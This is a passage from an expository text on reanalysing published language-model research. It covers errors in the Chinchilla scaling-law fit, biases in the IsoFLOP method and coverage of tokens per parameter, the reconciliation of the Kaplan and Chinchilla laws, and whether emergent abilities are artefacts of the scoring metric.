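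The same calculation with the exponents as printed, 0.34 and 0.28, gives 32 billion parameters and 93 tokens per parameter.

| Coefficients | Tokens per parameter at 10²¹ FLOP | At 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP | At 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, as printed | 50 | 93 | 153 |
| Published, unrounded | 34 | 59 | 93 |
| Refit | 22 | 18 | 16 |

Besiroglu and colleagues write that the published fit implies "approximately 70" tokens per parameter and that their own implies "around 20". Both figures are rough because the ratio changes with the compute budget. The unrounded published fit reaches 70 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times Gopher's budget, and the refit gives 20 at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

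Rounding has a large effect because the formula raises very large numbers to small powers. Rounding the two exponents lowers a from 0.4565 to 0.4516. With C/6 close to 10²³, that change alone makes the optimal model 23% smaller, though a slight rise in G brings the reduction to 20%. A smaller model leaves compute for more training tokens, and because D/N equals (C/6)/N², a 20% smaller model gets 57% more tokens per parameter. The refit is also sensitive to rounding, and rounding its exponents to two decimals would change its ratio from 18 tokens per parameter to 16.

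### Rounding and an optimiser that stopped early

In the first version of their reanalysis, Besiroglu and colleagues tested the printed coefficients because they had not yet found the more precise ones in the comments of the manuscript's source files.

For a run on 10 billion tokens, rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term B/D^β from 0.581 to 0.651. This increase of 0.07 is larger than the average error of 0.05 that Besiroglu and colleagues had found, and rounding α and E offsets about 0.01 of it. They had originally claimed that the published law "fails to fit" the data. Their revised version attributes most of the poor fit to rounding by Hoffmann and colleagues, though the unrounded coefficients still fit significantly worse than the refit does. Anyone who used the printed formula would have had the same rounding errors in their predicted losses.

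Rounding can't explain why the unrounded fit still leads to a recommendation of 59 tokens per parameter, or why the interval was so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues report the Chinchilla authors' explanation that the optimiser stopped before it reached the best coefficients. They cite a 2024 Twitter thread in which Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, discussed the reanalysis.

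The optimiser halted because the original code averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but with about 400 runs it makes the objective and its slopes about 400 times smaller. The optimiser stops when its progress falls below a fixed threshold, so the smaller objective let it stop before reaching the minimum. With δ at 0.001, a run with a 1% error has a loss of only about 0.00001, so the averaged objective was tiny from the start. When the Epoch AI team repeated the mistake on the recovered runs, using the optimiser's default settings, they reproduced the published law. This is also good evidence that they had extracted the data correctly and that the chart was right.

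Early stopping probably also explains the narrow interval. If each bootstrap fit stops soon after it starts, the fits end up close together however much the resampled data differ. The interval then reflects how little the optimiser moved and is almost no guide to the uncertainty in a.

This kind of problem also affects other scaling studies. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer examined why these studies disagree on questions such as the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and they list the optimisation method among the choices that can change a study's conclusions.

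Despite the acknowledgement, the preprint by Hoffmann and colleagues is still the first version, dated 29 March 2022, with the old coefficients. According to Sun and Xiao (2026), the chart is still the only public record of the runs behind the IsoFLOP analysis.

### A second extraction

Sun and Xiao refitted the formula to the 115 runs they recovered from that chart. The chart shows loss on an ordinary axis, so they didn't have to read losses from colours. They estimated a at about 0.50, and the bootstrap procedure that Hoffmann and colleagues describe gave an interval about 0.045 wide. Imprecise colour readings therefore can't explain the wide interval in the earlier refit. Both extractions use the same experiments, though, so their agreement doesn't rule out a fault in the original training runs.

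They also explain the narrow interval differently. In their tests, it reappeared when they started every bootstrap fit from the best fit to the full data, a common shortcut, instead of fitting each sample independently. They present this as one way such an interval can arise.

The two accounts are compatible. A fit that starts from the old answer should still reach the best answer for its own sample if the optimiser runs long enough, so the shortcut presumably distorts the interval mainly when the optimiser also stops early. But the shortcut affects only the interval, so it can't explain why the original coefficients were off. Early stopping accounts for both problems, and it is the explanation the original authors gave.

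### Uncertain parameter counts

All these fits take the size of each model as known. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the sizes in the Chinchilla paper are ambiguous. An appendix to the Chinchilla paper lists the parameter counts and dimensions of 50 models, and readers can use the dimensions to calculate the counts themselves.

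The smallest model has 8 layers, a width of 512, 8 attention heads of size 64, a feed-forward width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens. The vocabulary table has 32,168 × 512, or 16.5 million, parameters. Attention, the part of each layer that relates words to one another, normally has four square weight matrices per layer, which adds 8 × 4 × 512 × 512, or 8.4 million. The feed-forward parts add 8 × 2 × 512 × 2,048, or 16.8 million. The total is about 42 million, but the paper lists 44 million.

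None of the 50 models' reported parameter counts matched this standard formula. The gap averaged 7.4% and reached 15.2%. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted five attention matrices per layer instead of four, 44 of the 50 matched, and the largest remaining gap was 8.7%. They then ran the fitting code by Besiroglu and colleagues on three sets of parameter counts: the reported ones, those from the standard formula and those from the five-matrix formula. The five fitted coefficients did not differ significantly across the three, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. For each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by about 1.2 with the reported counts and by about 0.6 with the standard formula.

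Errors of 15% in the parameter counts turned out not to matter, so Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately distorted the counts in four ways to see when the results would no longer hold.

Multiplying every parameter count N by the same number c multiplies the fitted A by c^α and leaves α unchanged, because A/N^α then keeps its value. The best ratio of tokens to parameters shifts by the same factor at every compute budget. If every count were 10% too high, for instance, the refit's ratio would be about 9% too low.

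Adding the same number to every parameter count is more harmful, because an extra 40 million parameters nearly doubles the smallest model but barely changes one with 10 billion. When Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to about 40 million, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters rose or fell with compute instead of staying level. This kind of mistake can happen in practice because some researchers include the vocabulary table in the count and others leave it out.

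They also stretched or compressed the range of model sizes by raising each parameter count, relative to the average, to a power s. This divides α by s and again makes the ratio change with compute. The misread reference line in Jones's extraction was a mild case of this, with s about 1.01. They then multiplied each count by random noise, which lowered α and raised the ratio. Strong noise also made the 80% interval for the ratio about ten times wider.

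Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the main Chinchilla results withstand sizeable errors, which is true of the known errors in the parameter counts. Their own tests suggest a narrower conclusion about errors in general. Adding a constant to the counts or stretching their scale changes the trend in the ratio of training tokens to parameters, and that ratio must stay constant for model size and training data to grow equally. They also tested only errors in the parameter count, N, so errors in the recorded losses or in the form of the formula could still affect all the fits.

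### How much the correction changes

The correction applies only to the parametric method's coefficients and confidence interval. Other evidence also supports roughly equal scaling. The optimiser error did not affect the training-curve and IsoFLOP estimates, which were already close to 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran the IsoFLOP method on two other datasets, and got 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues later trained new models for *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, so their replication doesn't depend on the original runs. They started from Kaplan's set-up, corrected three differences in method, and obtained excellent agreement with the Chinchilla law.

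The ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter is less general than the finding that model size and training data should grow roughly in proportion. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work on the DeepSeek models that also found roughly proportional scaling, but with fewer tokens per parameter when the training text was of higher quality. The ratio of about 20 holds for the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used, at compute budgets near those they tested.

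Chinchilla's performance could not have revealed the error. Chinchilla beat Gopher, but every version of the formula predicts this because Gopher had only about one token per parameter. According to the refit, a model with 40 billion parameters and 59 tokens per parameter would have had a loss only 0.003 above the lowest possible for the compute budget. Loss changes very slowly with model size near the optimum, so even a threefold error in the ratio of tokens to parameters barely worsens the finished model.

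By the refit's formula, choosing the 40-billion-parameter model would have wasted about 11% of Gopher's compute, even though the difference in loss is only 0.003. At 10²⁶ FLOP, following the unrounded published fit's 93 tokens per parameter instead of the refit's 16 would waste about 23%. But Besiroglu and colleagues could only place the right ratio at that scale between 4 and 40, an uncertainty that the published interval didn't show.

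## Testing the design of other scaling studies

The Chinchilla refit exposed a mistake in how the original team analysed its runs. Outsiders can also check whether a team's runs could have answered its question at all, given the model sizes and amounts of training text it chose. Part of this check requires only a list of those sizes and amounts, not the losses.

### The IsoFLOP method in three steps

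Many laboratories plan their largest models with the IsoFLOP method, one of three that Hoffmann and colleagues used. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the method's users.

Researchers first fix several compute budgets. At each budget, they train models of different sizes, giving the larger ones less text so that 6ND equals the budget.

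Next they plot loss against log N for each budget. Loss is high for models that are too small and for models that had too little text, so the points form a valley. The researchers fit a parabola to it,

L = p(log N)² + q log N + r

and take its lowest point, the vertex, as the best model size for that budget. The vertex is at log N = −q/(2p).

Finally, they plot the log of the best size against the log of the budget and fit a straight line. The slope is the exponent a, and the intercept sets the overall level. Extending the line gives the best size for a budget far larger than any in the experiment. The same steps with D in place of N give the exponent for tokens, b, which should equal 1 − a.

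This method needs only simple curve fits, so it avoids the difficult search that went wrong in Chinchilla's parametric fit. Its weakness is that it fits a parabola to a loss curve with a slightly different shape.

### Why the vertex misses the best size

Let w be ln(N/N*), where N* is the true best size. At a fixed budget the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + Pe^(−αw) + Qe^(βw)

where P and Q are the size penalty and the data penalty at the best size. If α and β are equal, so are P and Q. The valley is then symmetric, and the vertex of a parabola fitted to evenly spread points falls exactly on the best size. If α is larger than β, loss climbs faster towards small models than towards large ones. A parabola can't be steeper on one side, so the fit compensates by moving its vertex away from the steep side. The estimate is then a model that is too large, with too little text.

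For 15 evenly spaced sizes between N*/k and kN*, the shift in ln N is roughly 0.114(α − β)(ln k)². A wider grid makes the shift larger because the loss curve differs most from a parabola far from the minimum.

Czech and colleagues demonstrated this with losses computed from the Chinchilla formula itself, with α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and no noise. When the grid ran from half to twice the best size, the intercept of the final line was off by 0.3%. When it ran from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, the error was 4.1%. Because the intercept is a logarithm, that 4.1% error corresponds to a token count 5.1% too low. The exponent was exactly right on both grids, because the shift doesn't depend on the budget. Every estimate on a given grid is wrong by the same factor, so the slope stays the same.

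An error of 5% in the token count hardly matters because loss changes slowly near the optimum. With more unequal exponents, 0.46 and 0.15, the error on the wide grid was 23%. Published exponents are usually closer together than that. In the list that Czech and colleagues compiled, only one protein model has exponents that differ by more than a factor of three.

A badly placed grid can cause larger errors. Researchers have to choose the model sizes before they know which is best, so they may centre the grid in the wrong place. A parabola fitted to an off-centre grid has its vertex too close to the grid's centre, even if α and β are equal. If the grid is off by the same factor at every budget, only the intercept is wrong, but if that factor grows with the budget, the slope is wrong too, and the error grows as researchers extend the line. In simulations that combined off-centre grids with very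 unequal exponents, the predicted token count was up to 35% too high.

### The Llama 3 points

Meta used the IsoFLOP method to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. Meta then extrapolated the trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times its largest experimental budget. This gave a size of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion training tokens.

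Czech and colleagues extracted the points from Meta's chart, using the SVG method from the Chinchilla reanalysis. They first repeated Meta's analysis and got a token exponent of 0.5368. Meta had published 0.537, so this is good evidence that they read the points correctly and processed them as Meta did. They then fitted the five-coefficient Chinchilla formula to the same points. At the final budget, the IsoFLOP line gave about 60% more tokens than the formula. Applied to Meta's figures, the formula would give an optimal model of roughly 640 billion parameters, trained on about 10 trillion tokens.

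Much of that gap comes from a small difference in slope. In the surface that Czech and colleagues used to simulate Llama 3, β is about 0.97 times α, so b is about 0.51. The final budget is about 155,000 times larger than the middle of Meta's experimental range, and over that distance an exponent of 0.537 instead of 0.51 adds about 40% to the token count.

They priced the gap by calculating the loss that the formula predicts for the IsoFLOP choice, then finding the smaller budget that could have reached the same loss with the formula's own best choice. The difference was 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. The dollar figure looks too low. They assume that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 50% of its rated speed, and their result implies that the whole training run cost about $21 million. But at the H100's usual rating for 16-bit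 arithmetic, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the run would cost that much at full speed. At half speed it would cost twice as much, and the waste would be nearer $2.8 million.

"Waste" here means a disagreement between two fits to the same points. Nobody has trained the 640-billion-parameter alternative, and Czech and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the Chinchilla formula is correct. Some evidence counts against that assumption. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula and compares the two on public sets of runs. On one large set, the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating to larger models was about three times the new formula's, though the two errors were nearly equal on the runs farthest from the fitted ones.

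The formula's coefficients also depend on which runs are included in the fit. When Czech and colleagues checked their software on 217 of the recovered Chinchilla runs, they got an a of 0.57, while Besiroglu and colleagues had got 0.51 from 240. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a larger change for the same data, where dropping the 16 runs with the highest losses from the 221 with at most 4 billion parameters moved the fitted exponent from 0.67 to 0.56. The confidence intervals around those two values are each about 0.02 wide or less, far too narrow to reflect the effect of this choice.

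Filtering also removes most of the disagreement over Llama 3. Czech and colleagues discarded points far to one side of a valley's minimum. They also dropped entire budgets where the valley was too flat to locate a minimum. The two methods then gave nearly identical answers, and the waste became negligible. For the Chinchilla runs, the same filters cut the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%.

Unequal exponents therefore can't be the main problem with the Llama 3 estimate. In the noise-free simulation of Llama 3, where the exponents are nearly equal, a grid that drifted to three times the best token count wasted only 0.2% of the budget. The reanalysis is stronger evidence that a few badly placed runs can tilt an IsoFLOP line than that Meta built a model of the wrong size.

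Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the full formula by searching over only α and β. For any given values of these two exponents, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds those three exactly. They compare the difficulty of this search with that of a search over all five coefficients using the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. In their example, it was about 3.5 × 10¹¹ for all five coefficients and 11 for the two exponents. In the five-coefficient search, the curvature along A and B is so shallow that an optimiser can meet its stopping rule before it finds their best values. Even in simulations where the IsoFLOP parabola had no bias, its exponent had about eight times the variance of the exponent from a full fit.

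### Runs at a single ratio

Some teams train every model in a study at the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. That may be a sensible way to train each model, but it's a poor way to estimate a scaling law. If D = kN in every run, the data term B/D^β becomes Bk^(−β)/N^β, which falls as N grows, just as the size term A/N^α does. If α and β are equal, the formula reduces to

L = E + (A + Bk^(−α))/N^α

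and the data can determine only the sum in brackets.

Suppose both exponents are 0.5 and every run has 25 tokens per parameter, so that k^(−α) is 0.2. The sum A + B·k^(−α) is then 300 whether A = 100 and B = 1,000 or A = 200 and B = 500, so both pairs of values predict the same loss for every run. But the best ratio of tokens to parameters, (B/A)^(1/α), is 100 for the first pair and about 6 for the second.

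In practice α and β differ slightly, which separates the terms in principle. With Chinchilla's 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio of the two terms changes by only 18% between the smallest model and one 15 times larger. A little noise in the losses can hide a change of that size.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, turned this into a test that needs only a study's ratios and a rough value of β. They calculate k^(−β) for each ratio and take the variance of the results, V. The design passes if V is at least

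τ = (1 + m)²/κ

where m is the average of k^(−2β) and κ is the highest condition number they will accept for A and B, normally 100. For ratios of 20 and 400, with β = 0.28, V is 0.0151 and τ is 0.0123, so the design passes. Ratios of 20 and 100 give a V of 0.0062 and a τ of 0.0128, so that design fails.

They screened 206 candidate papers and found 24 that had fitted a scaling law in both parameters (N) and training tokens (D) to runs whose token-to-parameter ratios an outsider could recover. Of these, 11 passed and 13 failed, including three that had used a single ratio. One failing study, by Hu and colleagues, recommended 192 tokens per parameter from runs that used between 10 and 60.

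The count of 13 depends on several choices. Nine of the ten failures with more than one ratio had condition numbers between 120 and 380, so they would have passed under a looser limit. The three single-ratio designs fail under any limit. Using β = 0.28 for every study would have made the split 14 to 10, and weighting each run as the underlying proof requires would have made it 9 to 15. Kricheli and colleagues disclose these alternatives, along with five amendments they made to their protocol after audits of the verdicts.

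Passing the test doesn't guarantee correct coefficients. The Chinchilla runs pass comfortably, yet the original fit to them was wrong. A design that fails can also still give good predictions. The team behind the OLMo models used a failing design to predict the losses of two larger models on a set of tasks, and was off by only 5.2% and 6.6%. A failing design can describe the combined effect of size and data well, but it gives weak support for any claim about how to divide a budget between them.

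### Does wider coverage improve predictions?

Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters. They compared fits to runs at 12 closely spaced ratios with fits to a grid that varied model size and data separately. The grid fits predicted held-out losses better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. All the comparisons reuse one set of trained models, so they show how much the fits vary but not how much results would vary across new training runs. Better predictions didn't guarantee a believable law. On Wikipedia text, the closely spaced runs gave an a of 0.36 and the grid gave 0.68. But the grid fit put E at zero, which implies that a perfect model could predict text without error.

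They then looked for the same effect in losses that other teams had published. Ten releases from nine studies were suitable. Five contain the final losses of 984 fully trained runs, and the other five contain losses recorded during training. From each release they drew pairs of equally large subsets, one with ratios all within a factor of two and the other with more varied ratios. They fitted a law to each subset and used it to predict the losses of runs with more extreme ratios.

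The varied subset won 47% of the comparisons on the five releases of final losses and 50% on all ten, so it had no overall advantage. On the five releases, though, each tenfold increase in the difference in coverage between the two subsets raised the narrow subset's relative error by 40% (95% interval 24% to 52%). On all ten, the increase was 4% (−10% to 21%). For groups of models centred at a billion parameters or more, the intervals include zero in both collections.

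Kricheli and colleagues wrote the protocol for this reanalysis before they read any losses, and then amended it six times. Two amendments repaired defects in the design. The other four followed results:

- After a first run that simply compared the two kinds of subset, they switched to the analysis that takes the difference in coverage into account.
- After a pooled estimate of 8% whose interval included zero, they reopened the search for data. This added two releases of final losses and all five releases of losses recorded during training.
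- After the interval for large models turned out to include zero, they raised the number of random seeds for that group from 5 to 512 and specified further analyses.
- They then extended the 512 seeds to every estimate.

They wrote each amendment before computing its new numbers, and they publish the result that prompted it, so readers can tell that the 40% did not come from the original plan. Looking for more data after an inconclusive result usually favours a positive finding, but here the largest collection gave the weakest result. The algebra for a single ratio doesn't depend on any of this, but the public data don't establish how much wider coverage helps studies that already use several ratios.

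### How many runs a usable fit needs

Five of the ten releases came through a collection that Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) assembled for *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They gathered losses and test results for 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to find out which practices best predict a new model's performance.

They found no fixed minimum number of runs needed to fit a scaling law. Predictions were generally most accurate when they came from models close in size to the target, which favours a few large runs. But two models that differ only in their random starting point can end with noticeably different losses, so several small models are sometimes more useful than one large one. Model families also scale similarly enough that an analyst can sometimes train just one model and take the other scaling parameters from different families.

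Choshen and colleagues also got substantially better predictions by including losses from partway through training. This is compatible with the objection to mixing intermediate and final losses in the Chinchilla fit, because the aims are different. Some bias in the coefficients is acceptable when forecasting the loss of one planned model, as long as the prediction is close. Deciding how to divide a budget requires accurate coefficients, and therefore runs that vary both size and data.

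### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

In Kaplan's 2020 scaling law, the optimal model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, compared with about C^0.5 in Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. In 2024, two groups independently reached other explanations, one almost entirely from published formulas and the other from new training runs.

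Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started from a difference in bookkeeping. Kaplan's team left the vocabulary table out of N and C, and Hoffmann and colleagues included it. From the list of model dimensions in the Chinchilla paper, Pearce and Song estimated that

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the count without the table. A model with N = 1 million really has about 5.7 million parameters, while one with N = 1 billion has about 1.05 billion. Between these two, Kaplan's count grows 1,000-fold and the total only about 180-fold. Leaving out the table makes small models look both smaller and cheaper than they are.

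"Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws" rewrites the Chinchilla formula in Kaplan's units, which exclude embedding parameters, and uses it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. In this artificial data, the best model size for a compute budget C grew as C^0.78 with the Epoch AI coefficients and as C^0.74 with the original ones. The relation is not a true power law, because the exponent in the paper's equation changes with model size. It is about 0.76 for the smallest models, peaks near 0.98 at around 2 million parameters, and falls to 0.51 for very large models. As a check, the researchers trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embedding parameters.

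Porian and colleagues instead rebuilt Kaplan's experiment and changed one thing at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text.

| Set-up | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
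| Tuned optimiser, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan's team first measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to correct for an unsuitable batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Leaving out the last layer, which turns a model's internal state into a prediction over the whole vocabulary, understates the compute of the smallest models by about 90%. Kaplan's warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the best total training length for many small models. Tuning mattered because the smallest models received only a few hundred updates with Kaplan's large fixed batches.

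Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length, as Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested, changed the exponent by only 0.03. The final set-up used no decay and still agreed with Chinchilla. On RefinedWeb, its best ratio stayed between 14 and 16 tokens per parameter at every compute budget, whereas the best ratio under Kaplan's set-up ranged from 8 to 1,536.

With almost no compute, Pearce and Song showed that the two published laws are roughly compatible once both use the same units. But their artificial data came from a formula fitted to Chinchilla's runs, so it could not reflect any fault in how Kaplan's team trained its models. They also extrapolated the formula to models far smaller than any in the Chinchilla study. Their close match to 0.73 therefore overstates how much the difference in counting explains. In the new runs, counting the last layer closed only about 40% to 50% of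 the gap between Kaplan's set-up and the final one.

Porian and colleagues could measure the effect of each change and rule out the decay explanation. Each set of runs took between 1.5 × 10²⁰ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far less than the 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla but about a thousand times more than Pearce and Song used. They still couldn't test Kaplan's original models, and how much of the gap they attributed to each cause may depend on the order in which they made the corrections.

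Porian and colleagues point out that one of the training faults is visible in a chart in Kaplan's 2020 paper, where the best training lengths are close to or below the 3,000 steps of warm-up. An outsider could have noticed the fault from that chart, but finding that it had raised the exponent by about 0.1 required new training runs.

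## Rescoring outputs: are sudden abilities an effect of the metric?

Scaling laws predict loss, but people who use or regulate a model want to know which tasks it can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that steady progress in loss can hide abrupt progress in abilities. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, and said that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from small models.

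Their examples came from other teams' published results. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the model with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, scored well above chance. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

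Flat scores across model sizes had already misled people. GPT-3 scored no better than chance at every size on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and the same general architecture, later scored above chance. If dangerous abilities also appear only in larger models, tests on small models give no warning of them.

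Wei and colleagues accepted that the scale at which an ability appears can vary between models. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance on 14 tasks on which the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models were near chance, perhaps because it had better training data.

### From steady tokens to a sudden score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's output into a score. Suppose that a model's loss per token on some task falls as a power of its size N:

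loss = (c/N)^γ

where c and γ are positive constants. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token, so

p = e^(−loss)

and p rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose the correct answer has k tokens and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, then

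exact match ≈ p^k

A metric that counts mistakes behaves differently:

expected token errors ≈ k(1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics give these results:

| p | Exact match | Expected token errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

A model that had cut its errors from five to three would still score under 3% on exact match. On a chart of exact match, it would look as incapable as the model before it. (An appendix to the paper swaps success and error in the second formula, but the main text has it right.)

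Under the power law, requiring k correct tokens instead of one moves the whole curve to models k^(1/γ) times larger, because k(c/N)^γ equals (ck^(1/γ)/N)^γ. With γ = 0.5 and k = 10, the curve moves to models 100 times larger, but its shape on a log axis stays the same. Long answers therefore shift the flat early part of the curve into the range of sizes that researchers happened to test, without making the rise steeper.

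How sudden the rise looks then depends on γ and on how far apart the models are in size. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their analysis, OpenAI offered four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. With γ = 0.5, exact match can climb from 13% to 67% across that gap. If one model is only twice the size of the other, exact match can gain at most 13 percentage points, so a bigger jump between them would require a faster fall in loss or some other explanation.

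Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. For example, one missed carry can spoil several digits. When errors cluster like this, a model gets more answers completely right than p^k predicts for the same p, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold, since a model gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.40 to 0.49 leaves the model with no credit, but a further rise to 0.51 gives it full credit. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one, improves from 0.36 to 0.26 and then to 0.24. But average accuracy jumps only if many questions cross the threshold between the same two model sizes. If they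 cross at different sizes, it rises gradually.

### Scores too low to register

A model with a low but nonzero ability can score zero on a small test. If it has a 0.5 chance of getting each token right, it gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand exactly right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 91% chance of getting none right. With 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right, so its ability would be measurable. One task that Wei and colleagues examined, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so its score can change only in steps of about 3 percentage points.

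### Three tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on language models' arithmetic, on published benchmark results and on image networks. Only part of this work was reanalysis.

| Test | Material | New work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic | Answers from four models | New queries, then rescoring |
| Metrics in BIG-Bench | Published scores and a hand-made list of emergent abilities | Analysis only |
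| LaMDA in BIG-Bench | Published model outputs | Rescoring only |
| Vision networks | Standard image datasets | Training small networks |

In the arithmetic test, GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When the same answers were scored by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, the models improved steadily with size.

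They also generated more questions, and on the larger test sets even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts. This is strong evidence that exact match hid real progress in the small models, but weaker evidence that improvement with scale is smooth, because none of the four models had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

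The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many research groups. Schaeffer and colleagues measured sharpness by dividing the range of a model family's scores by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. Scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 50 give a sharpness of 50, while scores that rise from 0 to 50 in equal steps of 12.5 give 4. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. Two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had compiled by hand.

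The 92% is hard to interpret without a base rate. If most BIG-Bench tasks use one of those two metrics, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause. Rescoring avoids this problem because it holds the task and the model fixed. LaMDA's outputs were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues took the tasks on which its score had jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The researchers couldn't rescore PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because those models' outputs weren't available.

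They also suggested that some published jumps could be due to chance, since a search over enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find a few. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but the figures they give (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000. That is still enough for some jumps to appear by chance.

In the third test, the researchers produced sudden abilities on purpose. They trained small networks of several sizes to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but the LaMDA and GPT-3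 results are better evidence on whether metrics created the jumps in language models.

### Three claims in one dispute

The word "emergent" covers three claims that call for different evidence:

- Smoothness is about whether a reasonable measure of the outputs improves gradually as models grow.
- Predictability is about whether someone who has only the small models can forecast the score of a large one.
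- Change inside the model is about whether a network abruptly acquires a new way of solving a task or slowly gets better at an old one.

Rescoring can directly test whether an ability improves smoothly. It can't establish whether the improvement was predictable, because a curve may look smooth once all its points are known and still be hard to extrapolate. It also can't establish whether the underlying mechanism changed, because two different mechanisms can produce similar outputs.

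Schaeffer and colleagues narrowed their conclusion as the paper went through review. In the May 2023 preprint, they called metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and accepted that others might be genuinely abrupt. In both versions, they said that large language models may still have emergent abilities.

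### Tasks that jump under softer metrics

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the argument in 2022, when they warned that exact match could make small improvements look like emergence. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. On all six, loss on the correct answers improved even among the small models that scored near chance. They didn't think the metric fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks and under metrics that give partial credit.

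In a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied to the critics by arguing, among other things, that exact match is often what users want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is arbitrary. This is a good defence of the metric, and the table above supports it. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 turns a system that usually fails on ten-token answers into one that usually succeeds. But the argument is about which changes matter to users, and it doesn't contradict anything Schaeffer and colleagues found about the cause of the jump.

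His other examples challenge the explanation itself. On a task of transliterating text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss curve has a large kink near the point where the score jumps, so exact-match scoring can't be the whole cause of the jump. He also pointed to tasks on which several partial-credit metrics rise at the same model size.

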